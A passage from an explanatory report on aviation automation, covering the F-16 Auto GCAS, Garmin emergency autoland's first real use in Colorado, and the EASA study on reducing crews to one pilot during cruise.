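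More reliable equipment would also reduce *S*. The Air Current points out that developers of autonomous aircraft are trying to build systems that, unlike MCAS, don't depend on a pilot stepping in quickly and correctly. If better design eliminated half of the 20 dangerous situations, a machine that made no mistakes would need to prevent only a little over 30% of the rest to match today's pilots. But it would be fairer to compare the machine with pilots flying the improved aircraft, because they would benefit from the same design.

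After Qantas 72, Airbus first relied on pilots to shut off a faulty air data unit, then gave software the job of rejecting its data. According to the ATSB (2011), eight days after the accident Airbus told crews to switch off an air data unit that showed signs of the fault. By November 2009, all of Qantas' A330s had new software that dropped the 1.2-second memory and automatically rejected a unit whose angle-of-attack readings were erratic.

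But a crew had found the remedy before Airbus did. In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft produced false stall warnings for half an hour. The pilots talked to the airline's engineers by radio or satellite link and switched the unit off, and the warnings stopped. The flight path was never affected, so nobody saw a reason to investigate further. The crew may have prevented a dive like the ones two years later, or the fault may never have led to one on that flight. Switching off a faulty unit is routine for pilots, but a machine could have done it in 2006 only if its designers had foreseen the fault, and they had not.

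## The fighter jet system that takes control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes over a fighter jet in the last seconds before it would hit the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2013 and on F-35s in 2019. Like MCAS, it moves the controls without waiting for the pilot's consent, but its designers ranked avoiding harm above preventing crashes.

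Fighter pilots fly working aircraft into the ground when they become disoriented at night or in cloud, concentrate too hard on something else, or pass out in a hard turn that drains blood from the brain. According to Air Force Materiel Command, such crashes destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people between 1979, when the F-16 entered service, and about 2010. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilots' deaths to these crashes.

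### Why warnings were not enough

Engineers first tried to prevent crashes into the ground with warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, react and pull up. It therefore also sounds in many dives that the pilot has under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) add in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that pilots missed warnings when they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not prevent these crashes, which were not related to how much flying experience the pilots had.

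A pilot who passes out can have only seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable. In April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, passed out about 3,500 feet above the ground with the nose pointing steeply down. Figures in the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash imply that a safe recovery became impossible about two seconds later. The pilot began to move the controls again after about five seconds, one second before impact. A Taiwanese pilot who passed out in December 2025 was much higher, and his F-16 fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

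### From a terrain map to a pull-up

The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radio altimeter, which could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 engineers switched to a stored terrain map. Griffin and colleagues describe the calculation, which the computer keeps repeating:

1. It locates the aircraft on the map and selects the terrain ahead, usually in a fan shape. The fan bends into a turn. In a steep dive, the computer selects terrain on all sides, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.
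2. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the map to a side view of the terrain.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery, which is a roll to wings level and then a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. If any part of that path touches the terrain, the autopilot flies the recovery.

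The computer therefore checks whether an escape would still clear the ground, not whether the aircraft is heading towards it. A pilot can dive at a target for many seconds without triggering the system, as long as a hard pull-up would still work.

The pull-up continues until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system. The pilot then regains control. Pilots can also override the system, as Defence Blog reports, or switch it off.

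### Do no harm, then do not interfere

The designers set three requirements, in order of priority. The system must not cause an accident, must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two, the system becomes inactive. Monitoring software checks the navigation data and other inputs, because the system should act only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. MCAS, by contrast, acted on data from a single faulty sensor.

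To find out what pilots would regard as interference, engineers measured when pilots pulled up without the system's help. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

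The system starts an automatic recovery when the pilot has only 1.5 seconds left to begin a pull-up that would avoid the ground, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Earlier attempts had defined the threshold as a height. But an aircraft at 600 miles per hour travels about 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds, and one at 300 travels half that, so no single height gives both pilots the same time to react.

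A pilot who knows where the ground is would normally have pulled up before this threshold, so one who hasn't is probably in trouble.

Test crews approached the limit gradually, starting with at least four seconds to spare and working down to three, two and finally 1.5 (Skoog, 2009, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*). Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 560, at least in the kinds of dive the crews chose to fly.

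### Thirteen pilots and twelve F-16s

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galor, the head of Lockheed Martin Israel, gave those figures on 2 December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. One of the pilots saved was a foreign student training in Arizona who passed out during a flight in 2016.

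These rescues are easier to verify than those by airline pilots, because the calculation shows that a crash was moments from becoming unavoidable. The evidence is strongest when the pilot was unconscious, because a disoriented pilot might still have pulled up in the last second and a half.

Even so, the Air Force and Lockheed disagree about the F-22, whose version of the system uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets instead of a terrain map. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three events:

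| F-22 flight | What happened | Air Force Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the disoriented pilot pulled up | Save | Not counted |
| Alaska, June 2020 | The system recovered an upside-down aircraft from a dive at about 600 mph | Save | Save |
| Pacific, March 2021 | The system pulled up at 4,520 feet from a dive at about 800 mph | Save | Not counted |

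Lockheed followed a separate Defense Department review, which confirmed only the Alaska case. In the 2016 case, the system warned the pilot, who did the flying, so counting it as an automatic rescue is generous.

Nobody appears to publish a matching list of crashes in which the system was on board but failed. From past accidents, developers expected the system to prevent 98% of collisions with the ground. Service experience is too limited to confirm that figure, because even with no failures, 12 successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 22%.

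Some F-16s without the system have crashed, possibly because they lacked it. One, an F-16C, crashed in Michigan on a December night in 2020, killing its disoriented pilot. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), the aircraft was at one point in a 45-degree dive at 7,500 feet, and an immediate 7 g pull-up would have recovered it in about 2,000 feet. The pilot pulled no more than about 4 g, and the dive steepened. An older ground warning would not have sounded, because the radio altimeter does not work at such extreme angles.

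This looks like an ideal case for Auto GCAS, but the system's monitors might have kept it inactive. Auto GCAS needs an accurate position to use its map, and the aircraft's satellite navigation was not working. The pilot had been trying to realign the backup navigation system in flight. Investigators thought the navigation problem had also contributed to the crash, so the same fault could have made the dive more likely and disabled the protection against it.

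Taiwan lost an F-16 without the system in January 2026. Its older F-16s have analogue flight controls with no software to modify, so engineers have to add digital processors first. Taiwan and the United States were still testing the installation in October, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, which would not have worked if the aircraft's mission computer had failed.

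### What pilots thought of it

Researchers studied pilots' trust in the system because a pilot who dislikes it can switch it off. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. The biggest reason the pilots trusted it was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability and its recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training.

Eleven of the pilots drew a graph of how their trust had changed in relation to what they thought the system could do. Most had started by trusting it too little. As they gained experience, their trust rose until it was only slightly below the system's abilities. Successful recoveries made them more positive, but the study did not measure how much an unnecessary one would reduce their trust. Most said they would accept a system that did the whole task and told them afterwards.

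Pilots disagreed about how much the system should show them. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the threshold for an automatic pull-up, and meet when the pull-up begins. Some pilots liked knowing what was about to happen and having the chance to pull up first. Others worried that pilots would use the arrowheads as a gauge for flying closer to the ground. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use tended to want them on.

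Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change the way they flew, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower. If the system prevents 98% of collisions, pilots would have to get into otherwise fatal dives 50 times as often to cancel its benefit. If it were inactive on 5% of flights, and pilots flew just as boldly on those, about 14 times as often would be enough.

These pilots had helped to develop the system, so they may have been unusually favourable to it. Some also thought that their colleagues needed it but that they did not. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, then interviewed operational F-16 pilots, and researchers surveyed 142 more online. In the survey, pilots who found the system useful were much more likely to use it.

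### A low threshold for a few seconds of flying

Auto GCAS does not have to fly better than a pilot in general, because it leaves pilots free to prevent every accident they can. Suppose that *d* aircraft a year would hit the ground without it, that it prevents a share *r* of those crashes, and that it causes *h* accidents of its own. It reduces accidents when:

*rd* > *h*

Auto GCAS takes control for only a few seconds, and it only has to fly better than a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Emergency autoland must do much more correctly because it takes over much more of the flight. In December 2025, it landed an aircraft in Colorado whose pilots were conscious but let it continue.

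The number of accidents Auto GCAS can acceptably cause also depends on how many it prevents. In 2016, more than 600 F-16s carried it, and it has saved about one aircraft a year. If each F-16 flies 300 hours a year, the fleet flies about 180,000 hours a year. The system would then cause about as many crashes as it prevents if it caused one every 180,000 hours. That rate is more than 5,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner, which is one in a billion hours.

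### Would it work on an airliner?

Airliners fly into the ground much less often than fighter jets, so a similar system would prevent fewer crashes per flight hour and would have to cause far fewer to be worth having. Passengers also move around the cabin, and a sudden 5 g pull-up would be much worse for them than the dives on Qantas 72.

An airliner could not perform that manoeuvre anyway, since designers typically allow for only about 2.5 g. At the same speed, an aircraft pulling 2 g takes about four times as long to change its path by a given angle as one pulling 5 g. The system would therefore have to act earlier, perhaps before the crew would pull up themselves, which would remove much of its protection against unnecessary recoveries.

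High terrain is another difficulty because a heavy aircraft may not be able to climb over a ridge and may have to turn. Trombetta, in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested software that compares three or five possible escape paths. An aircraft with several paths can wait until the last one is about to close, which restores some of the margin.

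The idea would work best for an airliner descending gently towards ground where there is no runway. A pull-up at 1.5 g could have stopped Crossair 3597's descent of about 1,200 feet per minute in little more than a second, though the aircraft would still have had to clear the hill. But the crew were trying to land, and a normal landing also brings an aircraft close to the ground at that rate. The system would have needed to know the positions of the aircraft and the runway accurately enough to tell this descent from a normal landing.

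At Amsterdam, an automatic pull-up would have been the wrong response, because raising the nose further would have deepened the stall.

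## A landing without the pilots: Colorado, December 2025

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, designed its emergency autoland for light aircraft whose pilot has passed out or fallen ill. The system chooses an airport, lands there and stops on the runway. The FAA first certified it in May 2020. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, became the first aircraft to use it from start to finish in a real emergency, although both pilots were conscious.

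### Nineteen minutes to landing

The King Air had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, with only the two pilots on board. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), it was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft began an automatic descent, then autoland activated and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

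An automated voice on the tower frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft was two miles from the airport but presumably still too high to land, and it flew a wide circle before lining up with the runway. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, but cleared it to land on any runway in case anyone on board could hear. It landed at about 2:20 p.m. The controller had already closed the airport to other traffic and could not say when it would reopen.

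Early reports therefore described a rescue of incapacitated pilots. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, quoted the FAA as saying only that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then corrected the story, saying the pilots had chosen to leave the system on while they monitored it, ready to take over. Niles, in *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over*, reported that the pilots needed no medical treatment.

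FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had opened an investigation, but neither the FAA nor the NTSB appears to have published any findings. The explanation of the crew's decision therefore comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending it. Some independent evidence supports the loss of pressure. Another pilot told AIN that he had heard someone report it on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The King Air also flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin.

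### From loss of pressure to a stopped aircraft

A pilot or passenger can start emergency autoland by pressing a guarded button. It also starts automatically after prolonged unstable flight or if the pilot stops responding. On a King Air 200, a pilot counts as unresponsive after 20 minutes of inactivity and a series of unanswered alerts, according to *Along for the ride*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA.

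A loss of cabin pressure triggers autoland faster. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* describes the sequence on the same type of aircraft. The descent mode arms when the autopilot is on and the aircraft is above 20,000 feet. If the cabin air becomes as thin as the air at 12,500 feet, the autopilot turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. If the pilot then does nothing for a minute, autoland begins. A pilot can cancel it at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button, so the Colorado crew could have taken control throughout the flight.

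According to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a notice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, the system then transmits a distress call and normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. The airport it selects must be within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter, and must have a published approach that uses satellite navigation.

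The software scores these airports on runway length, weather, terrain, fuel and whether they have a control tower, and it generally avoids the busiest ones. Twin & Turbine reports that the scoring takes less than a second and that each aircraft's manufacturer sets the weight of each factor. If the airport is more than 20 minutes away, the software also projects how the weather there will develop. According to Niles, the crew in Colorado were already heading for the airport the system selected, so the flight was an easy test of these choices.

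Garmin's system follows satellite guidance on the approach instead of the radio beams of an instrument landing system. Garmin first tried to use satellite guidance for the touchdown too, but the results varied with the quality of the signal, so engineers added a radio altimeter to time the flare. The system closes the throttles at about 45 feet. According to FLYING, it then lands firmly, as if the runway were always wet. It brakes along the centre line and shuts down the engines.

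| | Airline autoland | Garmin's emergency autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Radio beams from the runway | Satellite navigation |
| Choice of runway | The crew choose one with a suitable landing system | Software ranks runways with a satellite approach |
| Equipment failure | Backup equipment finishes the landing, or the crew take over | The system continues with whatever still works |
| Blocked runway | The crew go around | The aircraft lands anyway |
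| After landing | The crew taxi off the runway | The aircraft stays on the runway |

According to Twin & Turbine (2019), the system uses height from satellite data for the flare if the radio altimeter is unavailable, and lands without braking if a brake control fails. It cannot land without automatic throttle or the motor that controls pitch. If the satellite signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. Jamming could therefore keep it in the air until it ran out of fuel.

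Emergency autoland has no minimum cloud base or visibility, so it can land in fog, but it is not a Category III system that a pilot may plan to use on a foggy day. It cannot detect people or vehicles on the runway, and once it starts the final approach it is committed to landing. I have found no published wind limit in knots, but Garmin tested the system on the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop, up to the strongest crosswind in which Piper had demonstrated a landing.

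### Compared with an aircraft that nobody can fly

Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the system is for a "post-catastrophic" event. If nobody on board can fly, the flight will probably crash without it, so even a fairly unreliable system would save most of the aircraft. Garmin could therefore certify emergency autoland to a lower standard of reliability than Category III autoland, which also made the system cheaper. In 2023 the price for a King Air that already had the necessary cockpit equipment and automatic throttle started at about $33,000, plus installation.

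Suppose, as an invented example, that the system crashes on one emergency landing in 100. That rate is 100,000 times the Air Registration Board's limit of one fatal accident in ten million landings. But if every aircraft would otherwise have crashed, the system saves 99 of every 100 aircraft.

This argument holds however often anyone uses the system, because each person on board is much safer with it than without it. EASA rejects a different argument for airliners, that a dangerous system is acceptable because crews seldom use it. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) states a related principle, that the rigour of a safety assessment should match the risk that is acceptable for the operation.

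Garmin does not appear to have published the failure rate it had to meet, and there have been too few landings to estimate the actual rate precisely. AOPA's *Hands off* reports that the company had made about 800 automatic landings by January 2020. Even if all of them succeeded, by the 3/*n* rule we could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 270. The tests included difficult runways, such as a sloping one in Utah and one that Garmin had asked an airport not to clear after a snowstorm. But they were planned, and a real emergency may involve a damaged aircraft or an unconscious person slumped against the controls.

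The one successful emergency landing provides very little evidence of reliability, because it rules out only a failure rate above 95%. But it shows that the automatic descent, choice of airport, radio messages and landing can all work together outside a test.

More evidence will come slowly. The system was in more than 800 aircraft by mid-2024 and 1,700 at the time of the Colorado flight. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it was in more than 2,500 by October 2026, nearly 250 of them retrofits. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reports only one recorded real-world activation. These fleet sizes imply very roughly 5,000 aircraft-years of service. If one activation per 5,000 aircraft-years is typical, 2,500 aircraft would produce one every two years. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 would require about 300 successes,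 which would take 600 years at that rate.

The count of one evidently leaves out activations that pilots cut short. In September 2024, an unidentified object struck a Cirrus Vision Jet on its approach to Austin, Texas. The jet's emergency autoland then activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), cites this as an example of inadvertent activation. An unwanted activation is less dangerous when a pilot can cancel it, but nobody appears to publish how often unwanted activations happen.

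### When able pilots leave it on

The comparison changes when the pilots are able to fly. The Air Current reports that Garmin and the FAA did not quite envision conscious pilots using the system when they certified it. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event, and the company is now reconsidering some of its assumptions.

To continue the invented example, suppose that able pilots would crash in one such emergency in 10,000 if they flew the aircraft themselves, with or without the ordinary autopilot. Suppose also that if they left emergency autoland on and watched it, they would correct nine out of ten of its failures.

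| Who is on board | Chance of a crash with emergency autoland on | Chance of a crash with it off |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who can fly | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| Two able pilots | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The same system greatly reduces the risk for passengers without a pilot and makes it ten times higher for the two able pilots. In general, if the system fails with probability *s*, the pilots miss a share *m* of its failures, and they would crash with probability *h* on their own, leaving it on is safer only when:

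*sm* < *h*

Buffalo River's reasons for leaving the system on imply that *h* was unusually high. The aircraft was in cloud and icing over mountains, and the pilots did not know why it had lost pressure. Lack of oxygen can also impair pilots without their realising it. In February 2007, the crew of another King Air B200 depressurised the cabin after a windshield cracked at 27,000 feet, but they had turned off the oxygen before the flight. They passed out and came to only when the aircraft had descended to 7,800 feet, according to Twin & Turbine. The Colorado pilots had their masks on, but they may reasonably have wondered whether they could trust their judgement.

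The operator's other reason was that the system is all-or-nothing, so the crew could not keep its help with the descent and route while flying the landing themselves. I find this less convincing, because the crew could have disconnected the system at a lower altitude, used the ordinary autopilot and talked to controllers normally. The guarded button would still have been there if they needed the system again.

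The system is also harder for pilots to supervise because its displays are designed for passengers. In the Piper M600, they remove the engine gauges and show little besides altitude, speed, attitude and the route. A pilot watching this display is less likely to spot a fault than an airline crew supervising autoland, which raises *m* when the pilots are supposed to be the backup.

Official advice was against using the system this way. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, says that nobody should use it when the pilot is fully capable of landing, and warns that it might not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems. A Cirrus executive said that the company's whole-aircraft parachute is for a healthy pilot in a sick aircraft, while autoland is for a sick pilot in a healthy one. The Colorado flight was closer to the parachute case.

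But people in aviation had foreseen that able pilots would be tempted to use autoland. In 2020, AOPA called it a viable option for a pilot short of fuel in bad weather. FLYING later described possible future versions that would fly the aircraft, without the emergency messages, while the pilot cared for a sick passenger. Garmin told Aerospace America in 2020 that a system for routine landings would be much harder to certify. That makes sense, because such a system would have to match a working pilot.

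### An aircraft that cannot take instructions

Leaving the system on also affects people outside the aircraft. Emergency autoland announces where it is going, but controllers cannot slow the aircraft or change its route, so they have to clear a path for it. It may land against the flow of other traffic, and older software can select a closed runway.

The system does not avoid other aircraft either. Many aircraft carry TCAS, equipment that tells two converging crews which should climb and which should descend. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that emergency autoland will not follow these instructions, which may cause the other crew's instructions to reverse. IFATCA writes that emergency autoland can follow them, but this is probably a mistake, or applies only to some installations, because the FAA also says that TCAS is not connected to emergency autoland.

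Controllers support such systems, which are likely to save lives, but IFATCA wants international standards for how the systems behave and training for controllers. No standard phrase exists for announcing that an aircraft is flying itself in an emergency. Many controllers cannot hear the emergency frequency, on which the system sends some of its messages. It is also unclear who is responsible for keeping other traffic away from an aircraft that chooses its own path. IFATCA argues that controllers should not be held accountable for a loss of separation that such a system causes.

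The confusion in Colorado probably came partly from the radio design. The system's push-to-talk control transmits on the emergency frequency, where the other pilot heard the crew. The tower frequency carried the automated message, which always reports incapacitation. Under British guidance, controllers should assume a medical emergency. An additional message would let conscious crews tell controllers that they are monitoring the landing and can take over.

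## Flying with fewer pilots: the European study and learned landing systems

Garmin designed emergency autoland for when nobody aboard can fly the plane. Two other efforts would give machines more of the work on ordinary flights. Aircraft manufacturers want one pilot to fly an airliner through the cruise while the other sleeps, and engineers are training neural networks to find a runway with cameras.

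### One pilot awake

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner, and long flights often carry a third or fourth so the crew can take turns resting. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of extended minimum-crew operations, in which two pilots would take off and land together, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Airlines could then fly long routes with fewer pilots. Airbus argued that its new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. If EASA had agreed, such flights could have begun in 2027 or 2028.

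European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new arrangement would extend the break to two to two and a half hours. The autopilot would stay on throughout, and the pilot flying would wake the other if anything serious happened.

EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with fewer pilots could be as safe as flying with two. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) worked through events such as an engine failure, a fire or a sick passenger, and considered what the second pilot contributes in each case and what could replace that contribution. The study also included two simulator experiments.

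### Nine crews and a closed airport

In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe two scenarios, both starting in cruise. The captain left the simulator for a simulated rest in a briefing room or coffee bar, and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. When that pilot called for help, the captain returned within a few minutes but was supposed to only watch and be briefed until 15 minutes after the call. This delay simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

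In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called four times in 35 minutes as the patient got worse, then better, then had a heart attack. Meanwhile, crosswinds closed Lisbon, one of the nearest airports. Four pilots called the captain back after the crew's first or second call, and five waited for the last. Three of those five chose a new destination alone, and one of the three chose Lisbon. He noticed his mistake when explaining the decision to the captain.

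The final report cites this error as a sign of how vulnerable a pilot is when deciding alone. But a captain who had returned early also chose Lisbon at first without noticing the closure, so pilots can make the same mistake with a colleague beside them. A colleague helps because discussing the decision exposes the mistake. In this scenario the discussion came late, but in time for the crew to head for Rabat instead.

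The second scenario was a failure of two hydraulic systems. Three of the nine pilots rated their mental workload while alone at 8 or more out of 10, and one rated it close to zero. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because it triggered a second warning. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, which ruled out every nearby airport. They chose to fly about an hour further, to London, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. They may have done this deliberately, and the captains were involved by then, so it is weak evidence about flying alone.

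Most captains broke the 15-minute rule, five in the first scenario and six in the second. Some called the rule artificial. A captain is responsible for the flight and is unlikely to watch an emergency for 15 minutes without acting, so a safety case that relies on this rule would probably fail in practice.

The experiment was good at finding problems but could not measure how common they are. One of the nine flights involved a wrong airport, so the true rate of that error could be anywhere from about 1 in 350 to 1 in 2. No crew flew the same scenarios with two pilots throughout, and none of the captains had actually slept.

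### Five crews and an engine fire

The other experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), did let pilots sleep. The researchers had planned for ten crews to visit an A320 simulator in Braunschweig twice, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who came once each. The pilots were unpaid, the day began at three in the morning, and the subject was politically sensitive among pilots.

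This time the captain flew, and the first officer slept in the cockpit seat with electrodes on his face to record his sleep. Two crews completed a rest period of two and a half hours and had an engine fire 40 minutes later. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

| Average time from the fire warning | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer awake for about 4 minutes (3 crews) |
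|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent steps took almost the same time in both groups. The step in the last row was not urgent, and one crew accounts for most of the difference there. This is the best experimental evidence in the manufacturers' favour, but it comes from very few crews and fairly mild conditions. The recordings show that the first officers woke from light sleep, and waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably have been harder. Even so, one of the three who had just woken did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs.

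The pilots left flying while their colleagues rested may have been the greater worry. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They were bored, and some moved less or made fewer radio calls to avoid waking their colleague. The pilots had averaged less than four hours' sleep because of the early start, and no crew flew with both pilots awake throughout for comparison, so flying alone may not have been the main cause of the fatigue.

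Captains also hesitated to wake the first officer, even when they knew the procedure required it. In Munich, first officers said it would be even harder to wake a captain for what might be nothing. If the permitted length of a flight came to depend on both pilots completing their rest, cutting a rest period short could mean diverting, so the pilot flying would have a reason to delay asking for help when it was most useful.

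### What the second pilot does

A second pilot notices when the first stops functioning. In a 1971 study that the final report cites, crews took a minute and a half on average to notice a subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but an incapacitation would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

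The final report estimates the chance of sudden and complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, presumably per flight hour. If a catastrophic outcome must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, the aircraft and the sleeping pilot must cope with all but one in 1,000 such events. That seems achievable, because the autopilot would keep flying while an alarm woke the other pilot. Partial incapacitation is much more common and more difficult to handle, because a confused pilot may still be pressing buttons, and a drowsy one may look much like a pilot with nothing to do. European pilots in a survey mentioned fatigue more often than any other problem, and many had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so.

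Other failures leave less time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time. If the pilot flying also failed to get a mask on, nobody could fly the aircraft. An automatic descent like the one on the Colorado King Air would therefore be essential.

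Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. On Air France 447, less than four and a half minutes passed between autopilot disconnection and impact. A pilot who woke at the start of a similar emergency could contribute little, so the one already flying would have to handle it alone. But flight 447 had two pilots awake in the cockpit, and on Crossair 3597 the co-pilot did not object when the captain descended below the minimum. A second pilot can catch the first pilot's mistakes, but this check has failed in many accidents. Nobody has measured how often it succeeds, for the same reason that nobody knows how many accidents pilots prevent.

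The most ordinary obstacle is that a pilot flying alone may need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than the planned time alone at the controls. ALPA's *eMCO Medical Considerations* (2025) points out that a pilot with diarrhoea or cramps might have to declare an incapacitation. The other pilot would then have to take over while still groggy from sleep.

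### "Cannot be demonstrated"

The study concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker conclusion than that the idea is unsafe. The researchers could not estimate how well the systems supporting a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. They mostly assessed today's cockpit with one pilot missing, although the proposal was for a new cockpit.

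EASA defined the goal as an equivalent *overall* level of safety, which would allow a new cockpit to be worse at some things if it were better at others. The researchers instead looked for equivalent safety in each situation, and in some they could not show it. This stricter test resembles EASA's rule for automatic landing, which forbids averaging a high risk in fog over many easy landings. It is a sensible way to find hazards, but it could reject a cockpit that made flying safer overall, and nobody has added up the gains and losses.

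The benefits are uncertain too. Assuming that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, the final report forecast costs for equipment and training but no savings. The commercial case depends on regulators permitting longer flights if pilots rest during the cruise, but that would also make pilots reluctant to interrupt that rest.

Pilots' unions welcomed the conclusion. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told ICAO that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot replace one of the pilots. It went further than the study by doubting that the new threats could ever be managed to a tolerable level. The European Cockpit Association, whose statement appears in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, acknowledged that the conclusion was "not a final verdict". Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the unions want to protect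 jobs and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft. The unions' best evidence is the drowsy captains and the missing cross-checks, while the manufacturers can cite the engine-fire times and the naps that regulators already permit.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the outcome was expected, because EASA had announced in January 2025 that the cockpit would have to change first. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new "smart cockpit" equipment on flights with two pilots. The equipment would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and protect against security threats. Security matters because a pilot alone behind a locked door can crash an aircraft deliberately, as a Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015, killing 150 people.

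Starting with two pilots makes sense because it allows a direct comparison between the monitor and a colleague, but evidence on rare events will accumulate slowly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 4,000 hours a year with two pilots, and each pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation is one in a million per hour, there will be about eight cases a year. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one in ten would take 30 cases without a miss, or nearly four years. Evidence on drowsiness would accumulate much faster.

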